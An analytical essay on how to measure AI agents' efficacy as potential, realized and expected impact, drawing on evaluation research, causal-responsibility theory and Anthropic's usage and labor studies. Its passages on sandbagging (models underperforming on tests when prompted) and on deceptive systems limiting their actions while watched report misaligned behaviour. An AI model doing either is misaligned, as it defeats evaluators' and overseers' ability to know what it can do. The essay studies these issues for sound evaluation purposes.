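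A claim about what an agent could do should specify the conditions. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025), in *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations*, say an evaluation should specify, among other things, the exact version of the model, how the evaluator accessed it, its settings, any additional tools and its budget of text or queries. A claim about efficacy would also need to specify the agent's permissions, its users and the defenses of its environment. A complete claim might be that a given version of an agent, with a browser, a $500 spending limit and two hours per task, could book and pay for a business trip on ordinary travel websites.

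Whoever chooses the conditions can strongly influence how effective an agent appears. A developer can describe an agent under its strictest permissions to make it look harmless, or assume generous ones to impress investors. Using identical conditions for every system isn't quite fair either. Harding and Sharadin argue that each model should get the prompts that suit it best, because a prompt that helps one model may hinder another. A reasonable compromise for comparing efficacy is to hold tools and permissions constant and let prompts vary by model.

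Even with the conditions settled, tests may understate what an agent could do, partly because of how ability is defined. Evaluators can establish an ability by finding one set of prompts under which the agent reliably succeeds, but to rule it out they must show that no permitted prompt would work. Test results are therefore better at setting a lower bound on potential impact than an upper one. According to *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), it is extremely likely that current evaluations miss important threats or fail to bring out everything a system can do. Evaluators could defend an upper bound more easily if they had models and tools that attackers lacked, but they lose that advantage once a model's weights are public.

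A model might also underperform deliberately, which researchers call sandbagging. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that models could sometimes do this when prompted to, although the institute had seen no evidence of it happening spontaneously. The conditional account handles sandbagging in principle, since an evaluator would discard the results of a model that wasn't trying, but the behavioral test can fail to detect it. For example, a model that always gave the correct sum plus one would change its answer when the numbers changed and keep it when only the wording did. It would pass as trying to add, and the evaluator would wrongly conclude that it couldn't add. Harding and Sharadin acknowledge that behavior alone cannot settle what best explains an output, and that evaluators may have to examine a model's internal workings.

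Evaluations can also overestimate a model's abilities. Harding and Sharadin cite research that found GPT-4 had largely memorized a standard set of questions about cause and effect, so a high score on them was poor evidence of causal reasoning. This is why the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025) calls for suitable controls and baselines as well as serious attempts to draw out what a model can do.

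The definition also gives an idle agent the same score as a busy one. Suppose two companies buy identical payments agents with identical permissions. One agent processes a thousand invoices a day, while nobody at the other company uses theirs. The two agents have equal potential impact, yet an auditor who has time to check only one should check the busy one. Including the number of people with access among the conditions helps if one agent is available to more people, but not if both are equally available and one is used more.

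This is a serious weakness in a measure of how much agents matter now, but an advantage in a measure used to make decisions before agents have had any effect. A bank deciding whether to let an agent make payments has no record of its effects, and must decide before one exists. The AI Security Institute's self-replication tests, in which success rates rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025, are informative for the same reason, even though the institute had seen no model attempt self-replication unprompted.

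### How researchers measure it

Work published in 2026 measures parts of potential impact in two ways. One is to test how well agents perform. Lassiter and Bent survey the available metrics and benchmarks under five dimensions: environmental interaction, learning and adaptation, autonomy, goal-directed behavior and temporal coherence, which is consistency across memory, context and intent.Under environmental interaction, the dimension closest to efficacy, the usual navigation score rewards an agent for reaching its goal by a short route:

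SPL = (1/N) × Σ Sᵢ × ℓᵢ / max(pᵢ, ℓᵢ)

N is the number of trials. For each trial, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent reached the goal and 0 if it did not, ℓᵢ is the length of the shortest possible path, and pᵢ is the length of the path the agent took. An agent that takes the shortest path in one trial, reaches the goal by a path twice as long as necessary in another, and fails to reach the goal in a third scores 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average of 0.5.

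One tool-use benchmark in the survey marks a response correct if the agent called no tool when none was needed, or chose all the right tools and supplied all the right details when tools were needed. Such scores are evidence of what an agent could do in conditions that resemble the test. Lassiter and Bent report a warning from research on spatial tasks that agents trained at one scale fail at another, so skill at surgical stitching doesn't carry over to planning a city. Like the survey's tool-use index, these scores don't reflect what is at stake.

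The other approach is to grade what a system has access to. Safin and Balta define agency as what a system can perceive and affect, given its tools and the information available to it. They designed their five levels for regulated settings such as public administration:

| Level | What the system can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Model-only | Reason, draft and summarize from text that someone supplies | Summarizing a document in plain language |
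| 2. Internal | Use safe local tools, with no access to external systems | Flagging missing fields in a draft form |
| 3. Read-only | Read external sources but change nothing in them | Searching a database of case law |
| 4. Reversible writes | Make external changes that are cheap to undo | Creating a pending case note for a caseworker to review |
| 5. Committed writes | Make external changes that are costly to undo | Submitting a final legal filing |

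The scale separates what a system can change from who authorizes the change. Safin and Balta treat reversibility as a property of the action, so a system that can make final submissions is at level 5 even if a human triggers every step. This suits a measure of potential impact, but level 5 therefore includes systems whose effects are all mediated, because a human has to authorize them. As in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's matrix, a system's level does not depend on how many people it advises.

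The levels describe an agent's current access, so they follow the contextual reading, and a password left in a sandbox would not change an agent's level. They also don't depend on how capable the model is. An agent with a payment tool is at level 5 even if it is clumsy, and the most capable model is at level 2 if it has only safe local tools. Safin and Balta treat the model's capability as a separate factor that limits what a deployment can achieve.

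Potential impact depends on both skill and access, but benchmarks measure only skill and the levels measure only access. A sound assessment would start from the agent's real permissions and test how reliably it carries out the most consequential actions they allow. It would also have to record what happens when the agent fails. A benchmark scores a botched payment as zero, even though the money has gone to the wrong account. The ability to cause such an accident is also a power to affect the environment, and measures of success don't capture it.

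## Efficacy as what an agent has done

A busy payments agent and an idle one may have equal potential impact, but defining efficacy as realized impact separates them. Realized impact is the difference between two outcomes over the same period:

realized impact = Y₁ − Y₀

Y₁ is the outcome with the agent, such as the number of invoices a company paid in March. Y₀ is the baseline, what the outcome would have been in the same month without the agent. If the company paid 20,000 invoices and would have paid 18,500 without the agent, the agent's realized impact is 1,500 invoices, even if it handled all 20,000.

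Nobody can observe Y₀, because March cannot be repeated without the agent. An evaluator has to estimate it, and the estimate depends on what "without the agent" means.

### Choosing a baseline

Suppose a coding agent fixes 400 bugs in a quarter. Its realized impact could be almost anything up to 400, depending on what the company would have done instead:

| Without the agent | Bugs fixed anyway | Realized impact |
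|---|---|---|
| Nobody works on these bugs | 0 | 400 |
| Developers fix some of them by hand | 250 | 150 |
| The company uses a rival agent | 380 | 20 |

The figure of 400 measures only the agent's activity, 150 is the difference automation made at this company, and 20 is what this agent added over its competitor. A buyer choosing between vendors needs the last figure, but it is a poor measure of the effects of AI agents in general, because two excellent agents would each score close to zero whenever the other was available. Measuring the effect of agents as a class requires a baseline with no agents.

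Comparing an agent's work with a baseline can show that an apparent gain is a loss. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reports that AI tools slowed experienced open-source developers by 20% in an experiment that ran from February to June 2025. A count of the code those tools wrote would have suggested a large contribution. METR began a second experiment that August with more developers and newer tools, but it considers the results unreliable, mainly because more developers declined to take part if it meant working without AI. Those developers probably benefit most from AI, so the experiment would underestimate the speedup. As agents spread, Y₀ becomes harder to estimate because fewer people still work without them.

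One alternative is to compare people with their earlier selves. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) followed individual employees over time and found that their output rose as they adopted new AI tools. This controls for lasting differences between employees, but an employee's output may also have risen because they gained experience or moved to work that is easier to count.

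Random assignment can supply a baseline without removing the agent. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026) reports an experiment in which 50 professional analysts were asked to do a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, and researchers randomly assigned which option the agent would favor. The analysts chose that option 86% of the time. The agent's realized impact is smaller than 86%, because some analysts would have chosen the same option anyway. If each decision had two options and the agent's favored option was picked at random, analysts who ignored its preference would still have matched it half the time. The preference would then have changed about 36% of the decisions, assuming it drove no analysts away from the favored option.

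### Period, direction and unit

The length of the period matters most when an agent only speeds up work that would have been done anyway. Suppose a legal agent files an application on Monday that a paralegal would have filed on Thursday. Measured on Wednesday, the agent's realized impact is one application, but measured on Friday, it is zero. Measuring the effect in days saved avoids this problem. Short periods can also miss effects. If a coding agent introduces a security flaw in January and attackers exploit it in June, a report on the first quarter will not show the damage. Longer periods include more delayed effects, but they make the baseline more speculative, since somebody else might have introduced a similar flaw by June.

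An evaluator also has to decide whether good and bad effects cancel out. Suppose a robotaxi fleet avoids nine collisions that human drivers would have had, but has two that human drivers would have avoided. Its net effect is seven fewer collisions, and its gross effect is eleven changed outcomes. An insurer would care about the net figure, but the gross figure is closer to the concept of efficacy, which is a power to affect the environment for better or worse. The gross figure is also much harder to obtain, because experiments usually compare averages. An agent that saves an hour on half its tasks and wastes an hour on the other half has an average effect of zero.

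The remaining choice is what counts as one agent. Efficacy belongs to a system as configured, so two companies that build on the same model have different agents. Each company may also run many copies at once. Wilmers and colleagues found that by August 2026, interactive AI agents at Anthropic were working six times as many hours as employees.

The choice of unit can change the result by several orders of magnitude. Suppose one copy of a customer-service agent issues a $40 refund in a conversation. The retailer's whole deployment might issue 25,000 such refunds a month, worth $1 million, and the copies of the model at 300 similar retailers would together issue $300 million a month. Comparing all of these copies with a single robotaxi would mostly reflect the number of copies.

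The impact of a group of copies can differ from the sum of their individual impacts, because copies can replace one another. If they take customers from a shared queue, removing one copy changes almost nothing, since the others will serve its customers. Each copy therefore has a realized impact near zero, although removing all of them would leave the customers unserved. In financial markets the error from adding up individual impacts can be even larger. One copy's decision to sell may not move a share price, while the same decision by ten thousand copies could cause a crash. To measure the impact of a deployment, an evaluator should therefore estimate what would happen without the whole deployment, and to measure the impact of a model, what would happen without any of its copies.

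### When another agent would have done the same

The shared queue illustrates a general problem with comparing an outcome to a baseline. Suppose two monitoring agents detect that a server is overheating, and both send a shutdown command at the same instant. Either command would have been enough. If we remove one agent, the server still shuts down, so neither agent makes a difference by itself, even though the server would have burned out if both had been absent.

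Now suppose that one agent's command arrives a second earlier, and the other agent finds the server already off. Removing the faster agent would still change nothing important, because the slower one would have shut the server down a second later. The faster agent's realized impact is therefore zero, even though it shut the server down.

Both puzzles are familiar in the philosophy of causation. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, use the example of Suzy and Billy, who each throw a rock at a bottle with perfect aim. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it. Billy's rock would have shattered the bottle if Suzy had not thrown hers, but most people would still say that she broke it.

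Their solution is a definition of causation from earlier work by Halpern and Judea Pearl. Roughly, an act causes an outcome if the outcome would depend on the act under some contingency, even if it doesn't in the actual situation. If Billy had not thrown, whether the bottle broke would have depended on Suzy's throw, so her throw is a cause. Similarly, each of the two simultaneous shutdown commands is a cause, because whether the server shut down would have depended on it if the other agent had not sent one.

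By itself, this test would make Billy a cause too, since the bottle's fate would have depended on him if Suzy had not thrown. The definition avoids this by checking the steps between the act and the outcome. Billy's rock never hit the bottle. If we hold that fact fixed and imagine that Suzy doesn't throw, the bottle survives, so Billy's throw is not a cause. Likewise, the slower monitoring agent's command is not a cause, because it never reached a running server.

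The verdict depends on how much detail the description includes. A model of the case must record whose rock hit, not just who threw, to distinguish Suzy from Billy. For AI agents, an investigator needs to know when each command arrived and what state the system was in at the time, as well as which agents sent commands.

### Degrees of responsibility

Causation in this sense is all or nothing, so Chockler and Halpern add a measure of how much each cause contributed. An act's degree of responsibility for an outcome is

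1/(k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other changes needed to reach a situation in which the outcome depends on the act. If the act is not a cause, its degree of responsibility is zero.

They illustrate the measure with an election. If a candidate wins 11–0, changing one vote doesn't change the result, but it would if five of the other voters had chosen the opponent. So k is 5, and each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, so k is 0 and those six voters each have a degree of 1. The five who voted for the loser have a degree of 0.

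The measure applies directly to several agents that flag the same fault. Suppose n agents flag a fault in a piece of software and the company repairs any fault with at least m flags. One agent's flag becomes decisive once n − m of the others are silent, so each agent's degree of responsibility for the repair is 1/(n − m + 1):

| Agents that flag the fault | Flags needed for a repair | Each agent's degree of responsibility | Sum over the agents |
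|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | 1/3 | 1⅔ |
| 5 | 5 | 1 | 5 |

This describes the agents' impact better than the simple difference from a baseline, which is zero for every agent in the second and third rows. But the degrees often add up to more than 1, so they are not shares of the credit, and an evaluator cannot sum them across agents to get the impact of a deployment. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), which restates the measure, warns that it does not behave like a probability at all, even though it lies between 0 and 1.

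The measure also ignores the size of each agent's contribution. In another of the 2014 paper's voting cases, one voter controls a block of votes and can split it, while a second voter has a single vote. Even if the block has 1,000 votes, the second voter's degree of responsibility is 1/2, because splitting the block evenly, which counts as one change, would make the single vote decisive. The result therefore depends on what counts as one change and what counts as one participant. If ten copies of one model flag a fault and one flag is enough, each copy has a degree of responsibility of 1/10. If we treat the model as a single participant, its degree is 1.

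When one agent forestalls another, its degree of responsibility depends on which contingencies seem reasonable. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy a degree of 1 if we may consider a situation in which Billy throws and misses, because whether the bottle shatters then depends on her alone. If Billy never misses, we have to imagine instead that he doesn't throw, and this one change lowers her degree to 1/2. The faster monitoring agent would likewise have a degree of 1/2 if its backup were perfectly reliable.

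Chockler and Halpern point out that the measure can also describe fault tolerance. If each of three components has a degree of responsibility of 1/3 for keeping a system running, the system can survive the failure of any two. A company that installs redundant monitors therefore wants each one to have a low degree of responsibility. But the measure is awkward as a definition of efficacy, because installing a second monitor halves the first one's degree without changing what the first one does. The measure is more useful for dividing a known effect among several agents than for rating any one of them.

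Responsibility in this sense doesn't depend on what an agent knew. Chockler and Halpern define the degree of *blame* separately, as the degree of responsibility an agent should have expected given what it believed before acting. If only one of ten marksmen in a firing squad has a live bullet and none of them knows which, that marksman alone is responsible for the prisoner's death, but each has a degree of blame of 1/10. Realized impact corresponds to responsibility. An agent that deletes a customer's only copy of a file has caused the loss, even if it had good reason to believe there was a backup.

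### Can we observe efficacy?

The best argument for defining efficacy as realized impact is that effects leave evidence, such as a bank's record of a transfer or a police report of a collision. An auditor can examine this evidence without guessing which tools the agent might acquire or searching for the prompt that brings out its full ability.

Dung's claim that efficacy typically shows in overt behavior supports this argument because, other things being equal, Dung prefers accounts of agency that researchers can investigate empirically. But an observer can see how much help a system needs, which is not the same as how much difference it makes. Somebody watching the coding agent could see that it fixed 400 bugs without help, but not that developers would have fixed 250 of them anyway.

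Realized impact is only partly observable. We can observe the outcome with the agent (Y₁), but we have to infer the outcome without it (Y₀), and that inference can be as speculative as a claim about what an agent could do. Realized impact has the greatest advantage over potential impact as a measure when the baseline is obvious. If an agent wipes a database that nobody else was about to touch, the damage is a good estimate of its realized impact.

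A record of effects can also understate an agent's power, because the agent may have had no occasion to use it. Treating the slower of the two monitoring agents as powerless would be the exercise fallacy. A record can still support limited conclusions. If a payments agent makes 1,000 independent payments without an error, a standard statistical rule puts its error rate below about 0.3% with 95% confidence. That bound applies only to payments similar to those in the record, so it doesn't cover payments a hundred times larger or those made after fraudsters have learned how to deceive the agent.

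An agent could also hold back deliberately, so Dung makes an exception for deceptive systems, especially possible future ones that can reason about what others believe. Such a system might limit what it does while it expects people to be watching. The exception covers few systems today, but it is serious for safety because a deceptive system's record would be most misleading when its hidden abilities mattered most. Low realized impact is therefore good evidence that an agent has done little so far, but much weaker evidence that it will continue to do little.

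### What agents do in practice

Researchers have begun to collect large-scale records of agents' behavior. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) draws on two sources. The first is the company's public API, through which thousands of customers build products on its Claude models. The API data cover many kinds of agents, but Anthropic can analyze only individual tool calls because it has no reliable way to link them into sessions. The second is Claude Code, where Anthropic can follow whole sessions but sees mostly software engineering.

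Anthropic took a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the API and had Claude classify them:

- About 80% came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval.
- About 73% appeared to have a human in the loop in some way.
- Only 0.8% appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. This is about 8,000 calls in the sample.
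- Nearly half were for software engineering, and no other field accounted for more than a few percent.

The 73% figure is an upper bound. Anthropic checked the classifications by hand and found that Claude was nearly always right when it reported no human involvement, but sometimes reported involvement where there was none. Claude also counted almost any kind of human involvement, so many of these people may not have been gates in Baum and Laux's sense. Involvement was less common in harder work, appearing in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler.

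Claude also rated the risk and autonomy of each call from 1 to 10. One group of calls, to trade cryptocurrency for profit, averaged 7.7 for autonomy and 2.2 for risk. But Anthropic could not tell whether the trades took place, and believes many of the riskiest calls were security tests. A tool call is therefore evidence that an agent attempted an action, but not necessarily that the action affected the world.

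In Claude Code, people gave the agent more freedom as they gained experience. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without approving any actions in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. (A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it stops.) Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to monitoring the work. Some of the shift may reflect people changing a default setting, since Claude Code then asked for approval of every action unless the user chose otherwise.

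That default has since changed. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from August an automated check would replace most approvals on several plans. The company had found that users approved 97% of requests and started 25% of interactive sessions with approvals turned off.

The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in the autumn of 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then declined somewhat. The rise was smooth across model releases. If turn length had been limited only by what the models could do, it would probably have jumped with each new model. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3.

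Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete, with a 50% success rate, tasks that would take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic contrasts this estimate with its own turn lengths from about the same time, when the 99.9th percentile turn lasted around 42 minutes.

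These figures don't measure the size of the overhang, because five hours is how long a person would need for the task, while 42 minutes is how long Claude ran. In a January note on the limits of its estimates, METR (2026) stresses that the five-hour figure, a "time horizon", is not how long a model can work independently, and that models are usually much faster than people at the tasks they solve. Claude might well finish a five-hour task in a 42-minute turn. Anthropic acknowledges that the two measures are not directly comparable.

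People might also sensibly delegate less than the time horizon suggests. According to METR's note, a 50% success rate is too low for much real work, and some tasks are worth automating only if the agent succeeds at least 98% of the time. METR's estimate for Opus 4.5 is imprecise too, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The smooth rise in turn length is therefore better evidence for an overhang than the comparison with that estimate. It suggests that habits, trust and product design limited what agents did, but it doesn't show by how much.

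Estimates of what models can do have risen quickly since then. Cotra's *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) gives a time horizon of about 12 hours (confidence interval 5.3 to 66 hours) for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released two and a half months after Opus 4.5. METR published a further update in November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports that the best models can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Anthropic's measurements of turn length stop in early 2026, so they aren't comparable with these later estimates.

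The February study has other limits, most of which Anthropic states. It covers one company's models. Claude classified the data, and privacy rules prevented researchers from inspecting most of it. Sampling individual calls gives extra weight to agents that make many of them, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files. Customers may also review an agent's work later, where Anthropic cannot see it. Most importantly for efficacy, the study has no baseline, so it shows what agents did but not what would have happened without them. Like Stein's count of tool downloads, it measures one component of realized impact.

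Anthropic's June follow-up, *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), comes a little closer to measuring outcomes. It examines about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made about 80% of the decisions about how to do it. Anthropic counted a session as a verified success if Claude judged that the user had achieved their aim and there was firm evidence, such as passing tests. Users with at least intermediate expertise in the task reached this standard in 28% to 33% of sessions, and novices in 15%. But Anthropic could not tell whether anybody went on to use the code, so a session would still count as a verified success if the developer discarded the code the next day and it had almost no lasting impact.

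### Tasks models could do and tasks people use them for

In a labor-market study published in March 2026, Anthropic compares potential and actual use of AI across the American economy. It measures potential with a 2023 rating by Eloundou and colleagues of whether a language model could at least double the speed of a task. A task scores 1 if the model could do this alone, 0.5 if it would need additional software and 0 if it could not. To measure actual use, Anthropic counts a feasible task as covered if it appears often enough in work-related use of Claude. It gives full weight to automated use and half weight to use that assists a person, then averages the tasks in each occupation, weighted by the time workers spend on them.

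The gap between the two measures is large. In computer and mathematical occupations, 94% of tasks were feasible but only 33% were covered. Computer programmers had the highest coverage of any occupation, at 75%, while 30% of workers, including cooks, lifeguards and bartenders, had none. Anthropic suggests that legal constraints, software requirements, the need for human checks and the limits of the models all contribute to the gap. For instance, a model could in theory speed up authorizing drug refills, but Anthropic had not observed Claude doing it.

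The study is good evidence that use lags behind ability, but the 61-point difference is weaker evidence of how far. Coverage gives tasks that Claude assists with half the weight of tasks it automates. If a job consists of four equally long tasks, all feasible, and people use Claude to automate one and assist with another, its coverage is (1 + 0.5)/4, or 37.5%, although people use Claude for half the job. Coverage also leaves out the use of other companies' models. Both features exaggerate the gap, while the use of ratings from early 2023 probably understates it, because models can do much more now.

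Coverage still isn't realized impact, so Anthropic also looked for effects on employment. It compared the quarter of workers with the highest coverage to the 30% with none, and measured how the gap between their unemployment rates had changed since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. The change was too small to distinguish from zero, although the method could have detected a change of about one percentage point. The method would miss an effect that raised unemployment equally in both groups, because the gap would stay the same.

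AI may have affected hiring. Workers aged 22 to 25 started jobs in highly exposed occupations at a rate about 14% lower than in 2022, a result that was only just statistically significant. Anthropic notes that the young workers who were not hired may have stayed in their existing jobs, taken different ones or returned to education. Openings for one role may also fall while openings for a related one rise, so the gross and net effects on hiring may differ. This is partly why Anthropic chose unemployment as its main outcome.

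Later interviews suggest the same. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (November 2026) reports interviews with people at 58 companies that use Claude, who described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Logs of what agents did would not show this effect, because it consists of jobs that companies never advertised. The interviews have no comparison group, so they cannot establish how many of those jobs would have existed without AI.

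## Efficacy as what an agent can be expected to do

Before an agent is released, an assessor has no realized impact to measure. The assessor can consider its potential impact, but that doesn't distinguish a mistake the agent would make every week from a disaster that would require an extraordinary coincidence. Expected impact makes this distinction by weighting each possible effect by its probability, so it is in effect a forecast of realized impact.

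AI developers mostly don't use such forecasts. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, point out that companies' safety frameworks set thresholds for what a model can do rather than for the resulting risk. One likely reason is that complete risk models are extremely difficult to develop, as *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes. But leaving out likelihood can make the thresholds too strict, according to *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024), because other things may prevent the harm, such as criminals having no access to the model.

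### The formula

An agent's expected impact over a stated period is

expected impact = Σ P(situation) × P(acts) × P(succeeds) × size of effect

The sum runs over the situations the agent might meet. P(acts) is the chance that the agent acts in a given situation, and P(succeeds) is the chance that the action works if the agent takes it. The size of the effect is again the difference between what happens when the action works and what would have happened without the agent. If a situation comes up repeatedly, the expected number of times it occurs replaces its probability.

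Potential impact sets the first two probabilities to 1, because it assumes that the situation arises and that the agent tries. Realized impact uses none of the three probabilities and is the sum of the effects that occurred. If an agent took a 5% risk of wiping a database worth £1 million and the database survived, the realized loss was zero, but the expected loss was £50,000.

Suppose an adviser chatbot holds 1,000,000 conversations in a year. Clients act on 1% of them, and each client who acts moves £100, so the adviser's expected impact is £1,000,000. A trading agent can move £10 million in a single transaction but has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so during the year, so its expected impact is £10,000. The trading agent's largest possible single effect is far greater, at £10 million against £100, but the adviser's expected impact is 100 times higher. The trading agent would have the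 higher expected impact if its chance of acting rose above 1 in 10.

The ranking by potential impact holds only for single effects. If clients acted on every conversation, the adviser would move £100 million in total and rank first on potential impact too. An assessor could exclude this case by adding a condition that clients act on advice at the usual rate, but that would bring a probability into the definition of potential impact.

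The closest published work to the formula is in risk analysis. Murray and colleagues calculate risk by multiplying the frequency of events that start a harmful sequence, the probability that the whole sequence occurs, and the harm. For deliberate misuse, they split the frequency into the number of attackers and the attempts each one makes. A companion study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), combines these factors into expected economic damage per year. Efficacy is broader than risk because it includes good effects as well as harm. P(acts) also mostly describes the attacker in misuse cases, whereas it describes the agent when the agent is autonomous. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say their efficacy matrix combines its factors "in expectation", but the matrix has no place to enter a probability.

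### What a system can do and what it tends to do

P(succeeds) depends mainly on an agent's capabilities, and P(acts) on its propensities. Romero, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement*, describe a capability as what a system can do and a propensity as what it tends to do. For example, an agent may be able to delete a colleague's files but almost never do so.

Propensities can affect success too. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The average payoffs are $10, $15 and $5, so the second option is best. A model that is too cautious will take the first and a reckless one will take the third. More capability never hurts, but a model can have too much or too little of a propensity. They express this as

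P(success) = A × σ(a(θ − l)) × σ(a(u − θ))

Here θ is the model's propensity, and l and u are the lower and upper limits of the range that suits the task. The logistic function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1, the parameter a sets how sharp the limits are, and the factor A scales the curve so that it peaks at 1. If there is no upper limit, the last term becomes 1 and the formula reduces to a standard model of capability.

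Romero-Alvarado and colleagues then gave twelve language models instructions that pushed them toward one extreme or the other, such as avoiding or seeking risk. In most cases the measured propensity followed the instructions closely. A developer can therefore change how often an agent acts by rewriting a paragraph of its instructions, without making it more or less capable.

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues also tested whether propensities help predict which questions a model will get right. Adding propensities to capabilities improved the predictor's score by 0.019 on benchmarks it had not seen before, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. There was no significant gain on familiar benchmarks. The effect is small, but the benchmarks consisted largely of exam-style questions, which give a model little choice about whether to act. The researchers expect propensities to matter more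 for agents on long tasks, though they haven't tested this.

A propensity score does not directly give P(acts). Romero and colleagues provide multiple-choice tests for 28 propensities, including risk aversion and the need for power, each on a scale from −3 to +3. An assessor who learned that a trading agent scored −2 for risk aversion would still have to work out how often such an agent places a £10 million trade. According to *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), judging how likely a dangerous capability is to cause harm requires assessing the system's propensity to use it, but the science of measuring capabilities and propensities is still at an early stage.

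### Which success rate to use

The measured value of P(succeeds) depends heavily on what counts as success. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When a model had to answer all four variants correctly on every attempt, the average fell to 86%. When one correct answer in several attempts was enough, all five scored 100%.

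Each of these figures suits a different job. If an agent pays separate invoices and has one attempt at each, the single-try rate is the right measure, because a 97% rate means 970 correct payments per 1,000 on average, however the errors are distributed. An attacker who can retry a break-in without penalty needs only one success, so the most lenient score is more relevant. Consistency matters most for a task that one wrong step would ruin. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 97% of the time will complete a 20-step task without a mistake only 54% of the time. Rojas (2026) makes a similar point about compounding errors in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*.

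An assessor shouldn't copy the exam's figures directly into the formula. Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one of five models got wrong, so success on ordinary questions is probably higher. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, so an agent that works only with text should do better than one that has to read a screen. The exam also consists of single questions and doesn't test agents with tools.

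Failed actions need their own terms in the sum. If 30 of the 1,000 payments go to the wrong accounts and each is for £200, the agent has misdirected £6,000.

### Guesses about users

The probabilities of situations are the weakest inputs, because they depend on what people will do with a system they don't have yet. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that benchmarks can indicate whether a capability exists but not how likely or consequential its use would be. Incident reports are incomplete and often don't record what the AI contributed. Assessors therefore rely on expert judgment.

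Errors in the inputs multiply. If each of the four inputs could be off by a factor of three in either direction, the true value behind an estimate of £1 million could be anywhere from about £12,000 to £81 million. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) likewise says that it is hard to be confident in an exact expected impact without very high confidence in every input.

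The inputs may also be related. Jackson and colleagues observe that most current models assume independent inputs, and that this assumption is rarely justified. In the adviser example, suppose half of the conversations are with people who would move £10 but never act on advice, and half with people who would move £190 and act 2% of the time. The averages are still 1% and £100, but the expected impact is £1.9 million, nearly twice the original figure. Summing over separate situations avoids this error, provided the assessor knows which situations to separate.

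Murray and colleagues handle the uncertainty by using ranges instead of single numbers. They ask experts for a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and how confident they are that the true value lies between those two. A computer then draws a value for each factor from its range, combines the values, and repeats this many times. The resulting distribution supports claims such as "there is a 10% chance that annual damage will exceed $1 billion". To check their review process, they altered three of twelve probability estimates before showing them to a cybersecurity expert, who objected to all three. This is mildly encouraging, but it tested only one expert and doesn't show that the other nine estimates were right.

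The objection also applies to potential impact. An assessor who does not estimate how often an agent will act, and instead measures concern by the largest possible effect, is in practice assuming that the agent will always act. A rough estimate with a range that reflects the uncertainty is usually better.

### Rare, large effects

Suppose the trading agent also has a one in a million chance of setting off a market crash that costs £100 billion. This adds £100,000 to its expected impact, ten times the expected impact of everything else it does. If the chance is really one in 100 million, the crash adds only £1,000 and hardly matters. The score therefore depends mainly on a probability that nobody can measure. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in a million, an evaluator would need about three million independent trials without a crash.

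Even when the probabilities are known, the mean can be misleading. The trading agent will move either £10 million or nothing, never its expected £10,000. An agent certain to move £10,000 would have the same score, but a regulator might reasonably worry about the first agent and ignore the second.

The obvious remedy is to report more than the mean. For the original example, without the crash, and assuming that clients decide independently, the figures are:

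| | Adviser | Trading agent |
|---|---|---|
| Expected impact | £1,000,000 | £10,000 |
| Range containing the middle 95% of outcomes | About £980,000 to £1,020,000 | £0 |
| Chance of moving more than £5 million | Practically none | 1 in 1,000 |
| Largest possible impact | £100 million | £10 million |

The trading agent ranks first only in the third row, which is the row that matters to someone trying to prevent large losses. Some safety rules directly limit this kind of figure. Murray and colleagues cite American aviation rules, which require failures that would prevent a safe landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours, regardless of how the average flight goes.

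The adviser's figures are less reassuring if clients don't decide independently. If 200,000 clients consulted the adviser during a market panic and received the same warning, and half of them acted on it, those 100,000 would move £10 million at once.

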